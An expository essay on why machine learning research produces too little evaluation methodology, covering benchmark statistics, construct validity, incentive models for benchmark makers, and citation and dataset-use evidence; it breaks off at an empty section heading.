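# Why machine learning research produces too little evaluation methodology

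## What evaluation methodology is and what an undersupply of it means

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Most research papers in the field present a method (a model, algorithm or training technique) as a better way to do some task. To show that a method is better, researchers usually use a benchmark, which is a dataset, a metric and rules for using them, all shared by many groups so that they can compare results. Evaluation methodology is the study of how to measure machine learning systems. It covers how to design metrics, the statistics of comparing scores, whether a test measures what people think it measures, and how to check benchmarks already in use.

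Machine learning researchers have complained for more than thirty years that their field produces too little evaluation methodology. They usually blame incentives that reward inventing a better method more than discovering that a measuring tool is faulty. This explanation may hold for only some kinds of evaluation work.

### One classifier, one test set, one score

Suppose a hospital wants software that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Two research groups each train a classifier, a program that sorts images into classes. The two classifiers, A and B, are the methods. The dataset is a collection of X-rays that radiologists have labelled. The groups train their classifiers on one part of it, the training set, and test them on the rest, a test set of 1,000 images. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly. A labels 900 correctly (90.0%) and B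 labels 912 (91.2%).

The evaluation protocol is everything else that affects those numbers: how to split the data, whether a group may adjust its settings after looking at test scores, how many times to train, and whether to report the best run or the average. A dataset, metric and protocol published for others to use form a benchmark, and 91.2% is then the state of the art, meaning the best score so far.

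A dataset is easy to confuse with the task it represents. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how the field makes and uses data, separates the description of a task in words ("find the collapsed lungs") from the set of labelled examples that stands in for it. Strictly, a benchmark score measures performance only on those examples, and evaluation methodology is largely about what else a reader may conclude from it.

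B labels 12 more images correctly than A out of 1,000. An accuracy of 90% on 1,000 images has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, so either score could easily change by a point on a new sample of X-rays. But because both classifiers labelled the same images, the informative images are the ones they disagree on. Suppose they disagree on 60, with B right on 36 and A on 24. If the classifiers were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. If they instead disagree on only 20, with B right on 16 and A on 4, the probability falls to about one in 85. Both cases give the same accuracies, so readers can't distinguish them using a leaderboard that lists only accuracies.

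Training adds more noise, since the same network trained from different random starting values gets a different score. The remedy is to repeat the run and report the spread, but many benchmark makers do not. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques, cites Reuel and colleagues' check of 24 leading language-model benchmarks. At most ten involved repeated evaluations or a report of statistical significance, and only four came with scripts for replicating the results.

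Even a gap that is clearly larger than noise may not hold on other data. The hospital cares about the expected error, the average over all the X-rays it will ever take, and the test score only estimates it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together make the estimate sound: the test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be drawn independently from one population, and there must be enough of them. The first condition is harder to meet on popular benchmarks, because researchers watch each other's scores for years and copy what works.

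The best-studied case is ImageNet, the photograph collection central to the 2010s advances in image recognition. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test data by following the original procedure. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their ranking. The drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models, which counts against the suspicion that years of tuning to the old test had caused it. Recht's team blamed subtle differences in how they had collected the images. By analogy, a hospital that read 91.2% as a forecast could be far off, while one that only wanted to choose between A and B might still choose correctly.

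Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In a real case like the collapsed-lung example, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a classifier that found collapsed lungs with high accuracy and discovered that it was detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Most of the positive training images contained one. Without the chest-drain images, performance fell by over 20%, according to Eriksson and colleagues. Patients with drains have already been diagnosed, so the classifier worked best on the patients who least needed it. Someone had to look at the images to find the problem, because more test data from the same source would not have exposed it.

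Metrics can also go wrong without anyone noticing. The ImageNet competition let a model name five categories per image and counted the answer correct if the official label was among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earn full marks, while a list with two other breeds of schnauzer and the street furniture in the picture earns nothing. The designers allowed five guesses because an image can have more than one plausible label, as about 20% of them do by one estimate. Finding out how such a compromise affects the results is a research project in itself, and it yields no new method.

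### How the field publishes, and why the top score counts

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. Two of the most prominent are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Journals accept papers all year round, but they also use the conferences for visibility. For example, NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 papers from three journals a place at its December meeting.

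The main-track handbook of NeurIPS (2026) describes how the conference reviews papers. Authors submit an anonymous paper with at most nine pages of main text by a fixed deadline. Reviewers, who are often authors of other submissions, bid on the papers they want to review, and the organisers use the bids to help assign papers. Each reviewer grades quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and gives an overall score from 1 to 6. The authors then reply to the reviews. An area chair, the researcher in charge of a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the reply, proposes a decision, and discusses it with a senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs. The program chairs run the process.

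*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS received 21,575 main-track submissions, up from 9,467 in 2020, and accepted 5,290 (24.52%). The conference had 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs, or about 13 papers per area chair. The organisers concede that recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced people, and that even experienced reviewers struggle with some new topics.

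Under those conditions, a number that anyone can read is very useful. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch, a sociologist who studies the field, said that perhaps five graduate students can judge a given paper in detail by reading it and its code, but a benchmark score makes the contribution clear to everyone else. He added that scores let the field move faster than it could if it waited for peer review or agreement on theory.

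Machine learning researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the state of the art. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace this habit to DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA had funded early artificial intelligence work that fell far short of its promises, and in the late 1980s it adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework: a concrete problem, public training data, and scoring on data that the contestants had not seen. The organisers of NeurIPS evidently regard the habit as a bias to correct. In their 2026 handbook, they instruct area chairs to recognise that new approaches "can't initially yield state-of-the-art competitive results", which suggests that some reviewers ask for such results.

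The same handbook requires authors to declare their paper's contribution type: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility or Negative Results. Of these, only Use-Inspired explicitly includes new metrics, and they must be tied to a real-world use. A study of evaluation itself fits best in a separate track, which NeurIPS now calls Evaluations & Datasets.

### What undersupply means

Something is undersupplied when people produce less of it than they would if their reward matched its full value to others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit takes one researcher three months and uncovers bad labels in a dataset that 500 groups use. If it saves each group a week, it saves nearly ten years of work in total. But the auditor gets only one paper out of it, and three months on a new method might do more for her career. She would then sensibly work on the method, even though the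 audit would have saved almost forty times as much work as it took.

A count of published benchmarks therefore cannot show whether evaluation methodology is undersupplied. A field could release a thousand benchmarks a year and still lack that audit, or have three good ones and need no more. "Evaluation" also covers at least three different goods, so it matters which one is missing.

New benchmark datasets are the most visible part of evaluation methodology, and they seem plentiful. Eriksson and colleagues report that roughly 46% of the AI safety benchmarks found relevant in a survey by Röttger and colleagues dated from 2023, and that 15 more datasets appeared in the first two months of 2024. But many datasets go unused. Koch told AIhub that researchers on a given task do create datasets for it, but prefer to import datasets made for other tasks, partly because a paper needs a widely recognised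 benchmark to look legitimate. A field can therefore have many datasets and still use too few that suit its tasks.

Validated metrics and sound statistics are a separate good from datasets. The schnauzer problem and the missing significance tests are failures to provide them, and another dataset would not fix either one.

Audits and upkeep come after publication, when the makers have usually moved on. Paullada and colleagues describe an artist, Pipkin, who spent hundreds of hours watching every clip in an MIT video dataset, and an audit by Prabhu and Birhane that led to the withdrawal of the TinyImages image collection. As an example of what happens when nobody is in charge of a dataset after its release, they cite Duke University's surveillance-camera dataset, which showed people who had never consented. It was taken down in June 2019, but researchers kept using copies. Other sciences that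 have adopted machine learning now face the same need for audits and upkeep. In *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), specialists in atomic-scale simulation ask that benchmarks have a planned life cycle, including retirement, and that people other than the model developers maintain them.

Computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that benchmarks drove progress even though the field never worked out their methodology. He thinks this happened because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though absolute scores do not. The field mainly wanted to know which method to build on next, so rankings were enough, and better methodology might have changed few decisions. Hardt does not expect this to last. Developers now train language models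 on huge collections of web text, so outsiders cannot be sure what data a model was trained on. Current benchmarks also average over many tasks, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can reorder the top ones. If he is right, evaluation methodology has become more valuable, and an undersupply that did little harm in 2015 does more harm today.

### Wagstaff's survey of 2012

The complaint is much older than language models. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) recorded whether each of the 152 ICML 2011 papers not shared with another conference had experiments, what data they used, and whether the authors interpreted the results in the context of the field the data came from.

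Experiments appeared in 148 of the papers. (Wagstaff gives this as 93%, but it is 97%.) Of those 148, 57 used synthetic data and 55 used the UCI archive, a public collection of standard datasets on subjects such as irises and mushrooms. Thirty-four used only UCI or synthetic data, and only one interpreted its results in context.

In "Machine Learning that Matters" (2012), Kiri Wagstaff objected that an accuracy percentage is meaningless without knowing what the prediction will be used for. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for classifying irises, but a person about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or better. She asked researchers to measure effects directly where they could, such as money saved or lives preserved, and at least to explain what a gain in accuracy would mean for the original problem. She also wanted papers to be accompanied by short published comments from outside experts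 who were not involved in the work. Finally, she proposed six "Impact Challenges", including $100 million saved through better decisions and a human life saved through a diagnosis or intervention recommended by a machine learning system.

This evidence is limited, since it covers one conference in one year and Wagstaff does not spell out what counted as interpretation in context. Still, only one paper in 148 qualified, so a looser rule would have had to admit dozens more to change the conclusion. Her complaint was that researchers did not work out what their scores meant. They had plenty of datasets, though they chose the same familiar ones. Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, had made much the same criticism of the same archive in 1992.

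Wagstaff offered two explanations. The first is that interpretation is hard, because hardly anyone who uses a mushroom dataset knows about mushrooms. The second is that the field does not require it. Reviewers did not ask which errors a system made or why the authors had picked those datasets, and they often took a "machine learning contribution" to mean a new algorithm or a new theoretical analysis. She thought the second cause was more insidious, but her counts fit both explanations equally well.

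### Telling incentives from cost and difficulty

The evidence has to show which of the goods is scarce: datasets, validated metrics and statistics, or audits and upkeep. It also has to show whether incentives explain the shortage better than cost or difficulty do, since these explanations lead to different expectations.

If cost is the cause, expensive work should be missing most often. That is plausible for datasets. Koch told AIhub that really good ones can cost millions of dollars, and few institutions hold enough data to build them. Cost doesn't explain well why 20 of 24 benchmarks came without a replication script, since their makers must already have had working code. Repeated runs fall somewhere between these two cases. OpenAI spent an estimated hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI, according to Eriksson and colleagues.

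If researchers produce too little evaluation methodology because it is difficult, work should stall where nobody knows how to do it. Measuring whether a language model repeats stereotypes is hard because people disagree about what a stereotype is. But researchers do know how to compare two classifiers on the same 1,000 images, using a standard statistical test that dates from the 1940s.

If incentives cause the undersupply, researchers should neglect even well-understood work that takes few resources when it earns no credit, and do more of it when the credit improves but the resources required stay the same. NeurIPS made it possible to test this in 2021, when it opened a track for datasets and benchmarks. The cause may differ by type of work, since the resources required could explain why some datasets are never built, while incentives could explain why error bars go unreported.

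## Why a benchmark pays its maker less than it is worth to others

A published benchmark is what economists call a public good. Any research group can download it without leaving less for others, and the maker cannot easily charge them for it. The maker bears the whole cost but gets only a share of the benefit, as does the auditor of a widely used dataset.

In *Internalizing Externalities* (2020), Hill, Stein and Williams describe this problem for research datasets, which are often "expensive to curate but cheap to share". In their example, Williams and a co-author spent nearly ten years on a paper about patents on human genes, and much of that time went on getting public patent records into a usable form. They stopped once they had prepared data on the 1,500 or so patent applications the paper needed, without ever deciding against a public dataset. With a little more work they could have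 covered every application, and other researchers often ask them for the resulting estimates, but the extra work would not have helped their paper.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turn the argument into a small model of AI benchmarks. A planner acting for everyone would keep spending on a benchmark's validity until the last dollar added only one dollar of value. A producer who captures a fraction α of the value stops sooner, when the last dollar still adds 1/α dollars. If α is a quarter, the producer passes up improvements worth almost four times their cost. The shortfall follows from assuming that α is below one, so the model shows its direction but not its size.

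### An illustrative calculation

Academics who make benchmarks get mostly credit for them, meaning citations, reputation and eventually jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark takes a researcher 12 months, in which she could have written two method papers worth 1 unit of credit each. The benchmark gives her 10 units if other researchers adopt it and 0.5 if they don't. If the chance of adoption is p, her expected credit is 10p + 0.5(1 − p) units, which is more than the 2 units from the method papers when p is above about 16%.

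If adopted, the benchmark saves other researchers two weeks on each of 500 later papers, or about 230 months in total. The expected saving exceeds the 12 months spent making it when p, the chance of adoption, is above 12/230, or about 5%. At 10%, for example, it would save 23 months on average. Benchmarks with chances between 5% and 16% are therefore worth making for the field, but a researcher who wants credit will write the two method papers instead. At 2 units of credit per 12 months of work, saving 230 months would earn 38 units, so the 10 units she gets for an adopted benchmark are about a quarter of the value she creates.

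That calculation assumes she cares only about the average outcome. A PhD student who needs something to show for the year probably doesn't. If she starts with no credit and her satisfaction grows with the square root of her credit, so that four times the credit feels only twice as good, she would need an adoption chance of 29%. A senior researcher with the same attitude and 20 units of credit already would need only 17%, because one bad year hardly affects her record. In interviews for *More than Marketing?* (2024), a researcher who had developed benchmarks said of making a new one, "There's no ROI on that for a PhD student."

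The field could protect researchers from bad luck by rewarding good attempts that fail. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, explain why it mostly doesn't. Hiring committees see publications, but they can't see how hard someone worked or how risky the project was. A benchmark might go unused because of bad luck or careless work. If failure were rewarded as much as success, researchers would have no reason to work hard, so the community has to reward success more, and that pushes people towards safe projects. In one numerical example, the reward scheme that scientists would choose for themselves yields about a fifth less scientific value than the best possible scheme. The model assumes each scientist has only one project. Someone who runs a benchmark alongside several method papers can spread the risk, so the student's 29% is probably too high for that researcher.

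Break-even calculations of this kind also exist for real citation counts. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) found that papers in biomedical chemistry averaged 8.38 citations if they only revisited known relationships between chemicals, 11.00 if they reported a new relationship and 12.90 if they introduced a new chemical. For a scientist who wants the most citations on average, a new-chemical project is worth trying only if it is at least 65% as likely to succeed as a safe one (8.38/12.90), and a new-relationship project only if it is at least 76% as likely. Foster and his colleagues doubted that the real odds were that good, though they had no data on projects that never led to a publication. Scientists took such risks anyway, and winners of 137 scientific prizes took them more often than their colleagues. Some people may likewise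 build benchmarks that are a bad bet on average because they hope to make the next ImageNet.

The worked example's biggest omission is the value of the method papers to other people. The 5% figure weighs the benchmark only against the researcher's own 12 months. If her two method papers would have saved others about 36 months, the benchmark would have to save them more than that, and both thresholds would be 16%. The argument therefore holds only if method papers earn more credit than benchmarks for the same value to others. That seems plausible for papers that report a small gain on a familiar test, but the example assumes it without evidence. The example also treats method papers as certain to succeed, ignores the harm that a popular but faulty benchmark can do, and assumes that nobody else would have built something similar. Finally, the researcher has to guess the chance of adoption,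 so if she is too optimistic, she may spend a year on a benchmark that few people use.

### Effort moves to what others can count

The calculation treats a benchmark as a single product of fixed quality. But its maker also chooses how long to spend checking labels, and hardly anyone can see the result. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

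In the simplest version, a worker splits his time between a measured and an unmeasured task, and how tired he gets depends only on his total hours. The employer pays a bonus for measured output. Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one raises the worker's pay and takes no extra effort, so with any bonus, however small, he drops the unmeasured task completely. If that task is essential, the employer does better to pay a flat wage, because most people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as asked. When the tasks are less interchangeable, the bonus shifts only some of his effort to the measured task.

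Their examples include teachers who stop teaching creative thinking and writing when their pay depends on pupils' test scores, and factory workers who neglect shared machines when they earn a fixed amount per item. A benchmark is much like a shared machine. In the theory, an employer can remedy the neglect by paying for the neglected task, weakening the reward for the competing task, or giving the two tasks to different people.

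In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) tested this in Chinese factories by offering workers a bonus for quantity and having inspectors secretly check quality. Workers sacrificed quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose base pay was a flat wage. Their working paper (Hong and colleagues, 2013) reports a sharp fall in quality for that group and no effect on quality for workers already on piece rates. Academics look more like the flat-wage group, since they mostly get a fixed salary and compete for recognition on top of it. In *Multi-Task Agents and Incentives*, De Philippis (2021) studied academics directly, using a natural experiment. When a university strengthened its incentives for research, professors moved effort from teaching to research.

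AI tools may be making the problem worse. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that generating a research paper is becoming easier than finding out whether it contributes reliable knowledge. If the researcher in the worked example could write four method papers in her 12 months instead of two, at the same credit each, the chance of adoption her benchmark needs to break even would rise from 16% to 37%. The rise would be smaller if the tools also sped up benchmark-making, or if the growing number of papers reduced the credit for each one.

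### The Netflix Prize and MovieLens

A comparison from recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, comes close to testing these ideas within machine learning. Papers in that field compare a new method with baselines, established methods that the researchers run themselves. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) examined how well researchers had run baselines on two benchmarks for predicting film ratings. Both benchmarks use root mean square error, which measures the typical gap between predicted and actual ratings and penalises large misses more heavily, so lower scores are better.

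For five years, papers at leading conferences reported steady progress on MovieLens 10M over a baseline called matrix factorisation. This method describes each user and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists match well. Rendle and colleagues reran the baseline more carefully.

| Method | Published score | Score when rerun by Rendle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
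| Matrix factorisation, standard training | 0.8256 and 0.8030 | 0.7720 |
| Matrix factorisation, Bayesian training | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| Best new method (MRMA, 2017) | 0.7634 | not rerun |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation with rating dates and viewing histories | none | 0.7485 |

The old Bayesian baseline, which earlier papers had ranked among the worst methods, matched the best new one. With ideas almost a decade old added to it, the baseline clearly beat that method. From 2013 to 2017 the best published score had improved by 0.018, while just setting up the Bayesian baseline properly improved its score by 0.056. Error bars didn't reveal the poor set-up. One of the papers gave a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for its Bayesian baseline, but that measures only the variation within one set-up.

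The Netflix Prize went differently. Netflix offered $1 million to the first team to cut the error of its own system by 10%, and contestants spent about three years on it. They kept returning to plain matrix factorisation and publishing better results for it. On the ratings behind the public leaderboard, its error fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985. That is about as much as the leading entry improved in the whole year between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes (0.8712 to 0.8616). (Scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable with each other.)

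Rendle and colleagues attribute the difference to what each setting rewarded. A Netflix contestant benefited from lowering the error by any means, and tuning a known method was the surest way to do it. An author writing about MovieLens needed something new, because a good result with an old method was hard to publish. She may even have had a reason to avoid such a result, since every improvement to the baseline shrinks the gain she can report for her own method.

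The amount of tuning required is a poor explanation for the bad baselines, because Rendle and colleagues tried only eight combinations of settings for the standard version. The difficulty of tuning well is a better explanation, and they stress it themselves. They chose those settings from experience with the Netflix Prize, which one of them, Koren, had helped win. Still, much of that knowledge had been in print for years. The contest also attracted an enormous amount of work, so the two benchmarks differed in more than the kind of work they rewarded. The newer methods might also have improved with better tuning, so the reruns don't prove that those methods were worse. The comparison fits the incentive argument well, but it is only one pair of cases.

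Broader evidence comes from structural biology, where scientists race to publish the shape of a protein first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used a public archive that gives every structure objective quality scores. More promising structures attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first, which is hard to explain if promising proteins are just harder to work on. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

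### What makers gain besides citations

Makers do get some private benefits, such as being the first to use their data. According to Hill and colleagues, most observatories give the astronomer who collected the data 6 to 18 months of exclusive access before releasing it to everyone. A benchmark maker can likewise write the first papers on her data before she publishes it. But this only gives her a reason to include data that she needs herself, not data like the patent applications that Williams left out.

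Influence may matter more. Jason Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all used a multilingual maths benchmark he made, while his benchmark of microscope images of tissue got only 40 citations. He calls good benchmarks a powerful way to affect the field, though he thinks evaluation is "usually not rewarded as much as modeling work". If influence is worth another 10 units to the researcher in the worked example, her break-even chance falls from 16% to 8%, which removes most of the gap. The cautious student would still need 19%, because influence comes only if the benchmark is adopted.

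The pursuit of adoption also affects what makers build. Wei advises them to offer to run the benchmark on other people's models and to win over managers who will tell their staff to use it. He also recommends at least 1,000 examples and very accurate grading, which should make the benchmark better as well as more popular. His insistence on a single headline number is more doubtful, since it makes a benchmark easier to use but can hide what a model is bad at. Another common piece of advice is to launch with scores as low as possible. The blogger shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, thinks this harms benchmarks in the long run, and that makers should instead work out every way someone could raise the score. Nobody sees the loopholes a maker closes this way, whereas a low score is visible at launch.

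Large institutions have more reason than individuals to build benchmarks, because they use more of what they build. If the researcher's laboratory writes 100 of the 500 later papers and counts the time saved on those papers as its own gain, the break-even chance falls to about 9%. This fits Freiesleben and Zezulka's account, in which a few powerful institutions supply the most popular datasets and most researchers use benchmarks they did not make. Large institutions can also better afford to make datasets, so the pattern doesn't show which reason matters more. In arguing for a proposed scheme, *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) adds that a company that publishes its internal benchmarks can learn which AI systems do best on the tasks it cares about, but there are no results yet to support this.

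AI developers have other motives for funding benchmarks, such as advertising. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and the benchmark's maker kept the partnership quiet until o3's release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The funding paid for a demanding test that might not otherwise exist, but outsiders had less reason to trust the score. Esposito and Zhang argue that firms will generally favour benchmarks on which they expect to do well, and that this tendency grows as more money depends on the scores. A developer can do this without falsifying anything, by choosing which abilities to test. Private funding could therefore produce many benchmarks but too few independent ones.

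### Which work should be scarce

For datasets, the argument implies that too many teams will work on popular tasks and too few on specialised ones. Suppose several teams could each build a benchmark for the same popular task, and the field will adopt exactly one, with each team equally likely to succeed. If a team needs a 16% chance of adoption to break even, as many as six teams will find it worth trying, although one benchmark would have been enough. Nobody will build a benchmark for a specialised task if its chance of adoption is only 10%. Even the popular datasets will tend to lack whatever their makers did not need, such as wider coverage or good documentation.

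The multitask problem probably holds back work on metrics and statistics more than cost does. A carefully validated metric and a careless one both produce a single number in a results table, so readers can't easily reward the maker who did the extra work. We would therefore expect the field to have many new metrics and few studies of whether they work. We would also expect error bars and well-tuned baselines to be scarce even where they take little effort, because the author does the work, readers get the benefit, and the result may make her method look worse.

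Maintaining a benchmark earns the least reward. Most of the credit goes to the release, and *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) warns that credit for contributions to driving datasets can disappear after that. Yet the cost of maintenance tends to rise. Esposito and Zhang point out that a question separates the best models only if it is about as hard as those models can manage, so writing replacement questions takes rarer experts as models improve. They support this with pay data from micro1, which supplies such experts and so has an interest in the conclusion. The pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of its tasks than for the easiest quarter.

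Makers are still likely to do the upkeep that they can publish, because a new version with its own name and paper earns them credit again, while correcting a label in the old version earns almost none. If makers corrected old benchmarks as readily as they release successors, that would count against the argument.

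## How citations are shared out among datasets, benchmarks and methods

The argument that incentives discourage researchers from making benchmarks depends on method papers earning more credit than equally useful benchmarks. Citations are the part of that credit that anyone can count. Researchers often say that citations favour methods, but there is little evidence either way.

Some of the field's most cited papers introduced measuring tools. The 2009 paper on ImageNet has tens of thousands of citations, as does the 2002 paper on BLEU, a metric that scores a machine translation by how many short word sequences it shares with human translations. Very few method papers are cited that often, though the most successful are cited more. The 2015 paper on residual networks, a type of neural network made famous by winning the ImageNet competition, has more than 100,000 citations. A benchmark can bring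 its creators a very large number of citations, but these cases are a poor guide to what someone starting a benchmark should expect.

### Average papers and typical papers

A few papers get so many citations that the mean is far above what a typical paper gets. *Examining Citations of Natural Language Processing Literature* (Mohammad, 2020) reports a mean of 45 citations and a median of 12, based on Google Scholar counts for 26,949 papers published up to 2016. A fair comparison of benchmarks and methods therefore needs both the mean and the median, for papers of similar age and topic.

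Nobody seems to have published this comparison for the two tracks at NeurIPS, though they would be a natural place to make it. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares 31 benchmark papers with 382 other papers, all from between November 2022 and November 2024, on three safety problems of language models: jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads) and hallucination (plausible but false statements). The comparison group excludes surveys but is not limited to methods papers.

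The benchmark papers averaged 30.6 citations and the others 47.8, which supports the common claim. But the effect size that Chu and colleagues report implies that a randomly chosen benchmark paper has more citations than a randomly chosen paper from the other group about 56.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The margin of error is about 47% to 66%, so the groups may well be equal, but a typical benchmark paper is unlikely to be far behind. A small number of very highly cited papers must account for the other group's higher average. Dividing citations by each paper's age made little difference. The benchmark papers averaged 0.095 citations a day and the others 0.114, again without a significant difference in rank.

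This is a single comparison in a young field, and the results varied by topic. On prompt injection, the two averages were almost the same (20.0 and 19.7), while hallucination benchmarks averaged well below the comparison papers. The comparison papers came from four curated reading lists, which probably leave out many obscure papers. All 31 benchmark papers were on the same lists, but if the lists omit obscure method papers more often than obscure benchmarks, the comparison understates how well benchmarks are cited relative to methods.

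Researchers disagree about which kind of paper has more influence. When Chu and colleagues surveyed 42 of them, 21 chose non-benchmark work, 17 chose benchmarks and four were unsure. Three of those four said that non-benchmark work can have more influence than benchmarks but can also have very little, which is roughly what the citation counts suggest.

Language research offers another partial comparison, because it has long held contests called shared tasks. The organisers release data and a metric, teams enter their systems, and both groups publish papers. Mohammad found that many of the organisers' papers were highly cited, as were the winning teams' papers, while most of the other teams' papers had far fewer citations.

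Evidence from LREC, a conference on language resources and evaluation, points the other way. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) notes that most LREC papers focus on releasing datasets, and Mohammad found that LREC papers get fewer citations than papers at the leading language conferences. However, LREC accepts about 60% of submissions (Mohammad, 2019, *The State of NLP Literature*), whereas the leading conferences are much more selective. These figures don't show whether readers value datasets less or LREC accepts more weak papers.

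All these comparisons count citations per paper without accounting for how long each paper took. Benchmark papers could therefore still receive fewer citations per month of work than other papers.

### Most datasets have few users

The best evidence on how unevenly researchers use datasets comes from *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), which drew on Papers with Code, a website that recorded which papers used which datasets. Volunteers entered some of the records, and Facebook software found others by searching papers for dataset names. In June 2021, the site listed 4,384 datasets. On a strict count, 3,760 of them were each used in fewer than five papers, and only eight had more than 500 uses: ImageNet, COCO, MNIST, Cityscapes, KITTI, CelebA, SQuAD and the Penn Treebank.

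Koch and colleagues then grouped papers by task, such as image generation or sentiment analysis, and studied the 133 larger task communities. These covered 26,691 papers and 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets. For each task, they measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income and wealth. It is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. The version that Koch and colleagues used, which corrects for small samples, is

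G = (average difference in uses between two datasets) / (2 × average uses per dataset),

where the top line averages over every pair of datasets in the task.

The median Gini coefficient for dataset use across tasks was 0.60 in 2020. A task with five datasets would have that coefficient if one dataset had 68 uses and the other four had 8 each. Of the ten possible pairs, four differ by 60 uses and six don't differ, so the average difference is 24. Dividing 24 by 40, which is twice the average of 20 uses per dataset, gives 0.60.

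Concentration rose between 2015 and 2020. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient increased by 0.113, after adjusting for the size and age of each task. In the example, that is about the same as the leading dataset going from 59 uses out of 100 to 68.

Koch told AIhub that communities were using fewer and fewer datasets, but a rising Gini coefficient doesn't prove this. If five new datasets with one use each were added to the five in the example, the coefficient would rise from 0.60 to 0.76, even though nobody had stopped using the old ones. Some of the rise may therefore reflect a growing number of datasets that hardly anyone uses, which is just as discouraging for someone deciding whether to make one.

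Many of the datasets researchers use come from other tasks. The table gives the median task in each area. The methodology tasks are technical problems such as transfer learning (reusing what a model learned on one task for another).

| Area | Share of use that goes to datasets from other tasks | Share of datasets made for the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| All 133 tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
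| Methodology | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

A task at both medians in the first row that has eight datasets would have five home-made ones and three borrowed ones. The borrowed ones would account for 58% of the use, so each would get more than twice as much use as a home-made one. This is partly a selection effect, because researchers mostly borrow datasets that are already popular. Even so, the maker of a specialised dataset has to compete with datasets such as ImageNet, which was made for recognising objects but is now also common in work on generating images. Only 7.5% of image-generation papers on the site used a dataset designed for that task.

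Koch and colleagues also traced datasets to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced them. Twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 uses. Under a looser definition of use, nine institutions accounted for more than half. Princeton came first, presumably because of ImageNet, followed by Stanford, Microsoft and AT&T. The Gini coefficient for institutions exceeded 0.80 in the most recent years.

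Language research is a partial exception. Its communities made more of their own datasets and borrowed fewer, and concentration rose more slowly than elsewhere, if it rose at all. Koch and colleagues suggest that language communities may be larger and more coherent, or that text is easier to collect and label than other data. The difference in the trend is their least certain result, because it stopped being statistically significant when they added the smaller tasks. Within language research, Zeng, Li and colleagues catalogued 57 tasks and datasets for testing whether programs understand a text in *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), and complained that most researchers focus on a few popular ones.

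The rest of Koch and colleagues' findings are fairly robust. Papers with Code covered only 59% of the papers at leading conferences from 2015 to 2020, but those papers had 89% of the citations. A different measure of evenness gave the same trend. The main analysis left out datasets used only by their makers, so the coefficients understate how unevenly use is spread across all published datasets. However, the records end before the NeurIPS datasets track opened, and they count uses, not citations.

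Newer citation figures come from a much smaller field, neuromorphic engineering, which builds sensors and computers modelled on the nervous system. *LAND* (Cohen and Marcireau, 2026) studied 423 of the field's datasets. Most of the data came from event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. There were about 14 papers citing datasets for every new dataset, but the median paper cited only one dataset, and the papers citing the most were mainly surveys, one of which cited 92. The Gini coefficient for new citations reached 0.65 in 2025, the highest yet. Cohen and Marcireau note that this is close to the figure for scientific citations worldwide, so citations may be shared no more unequally among datasets than among papers in general.

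### How credit goes missing

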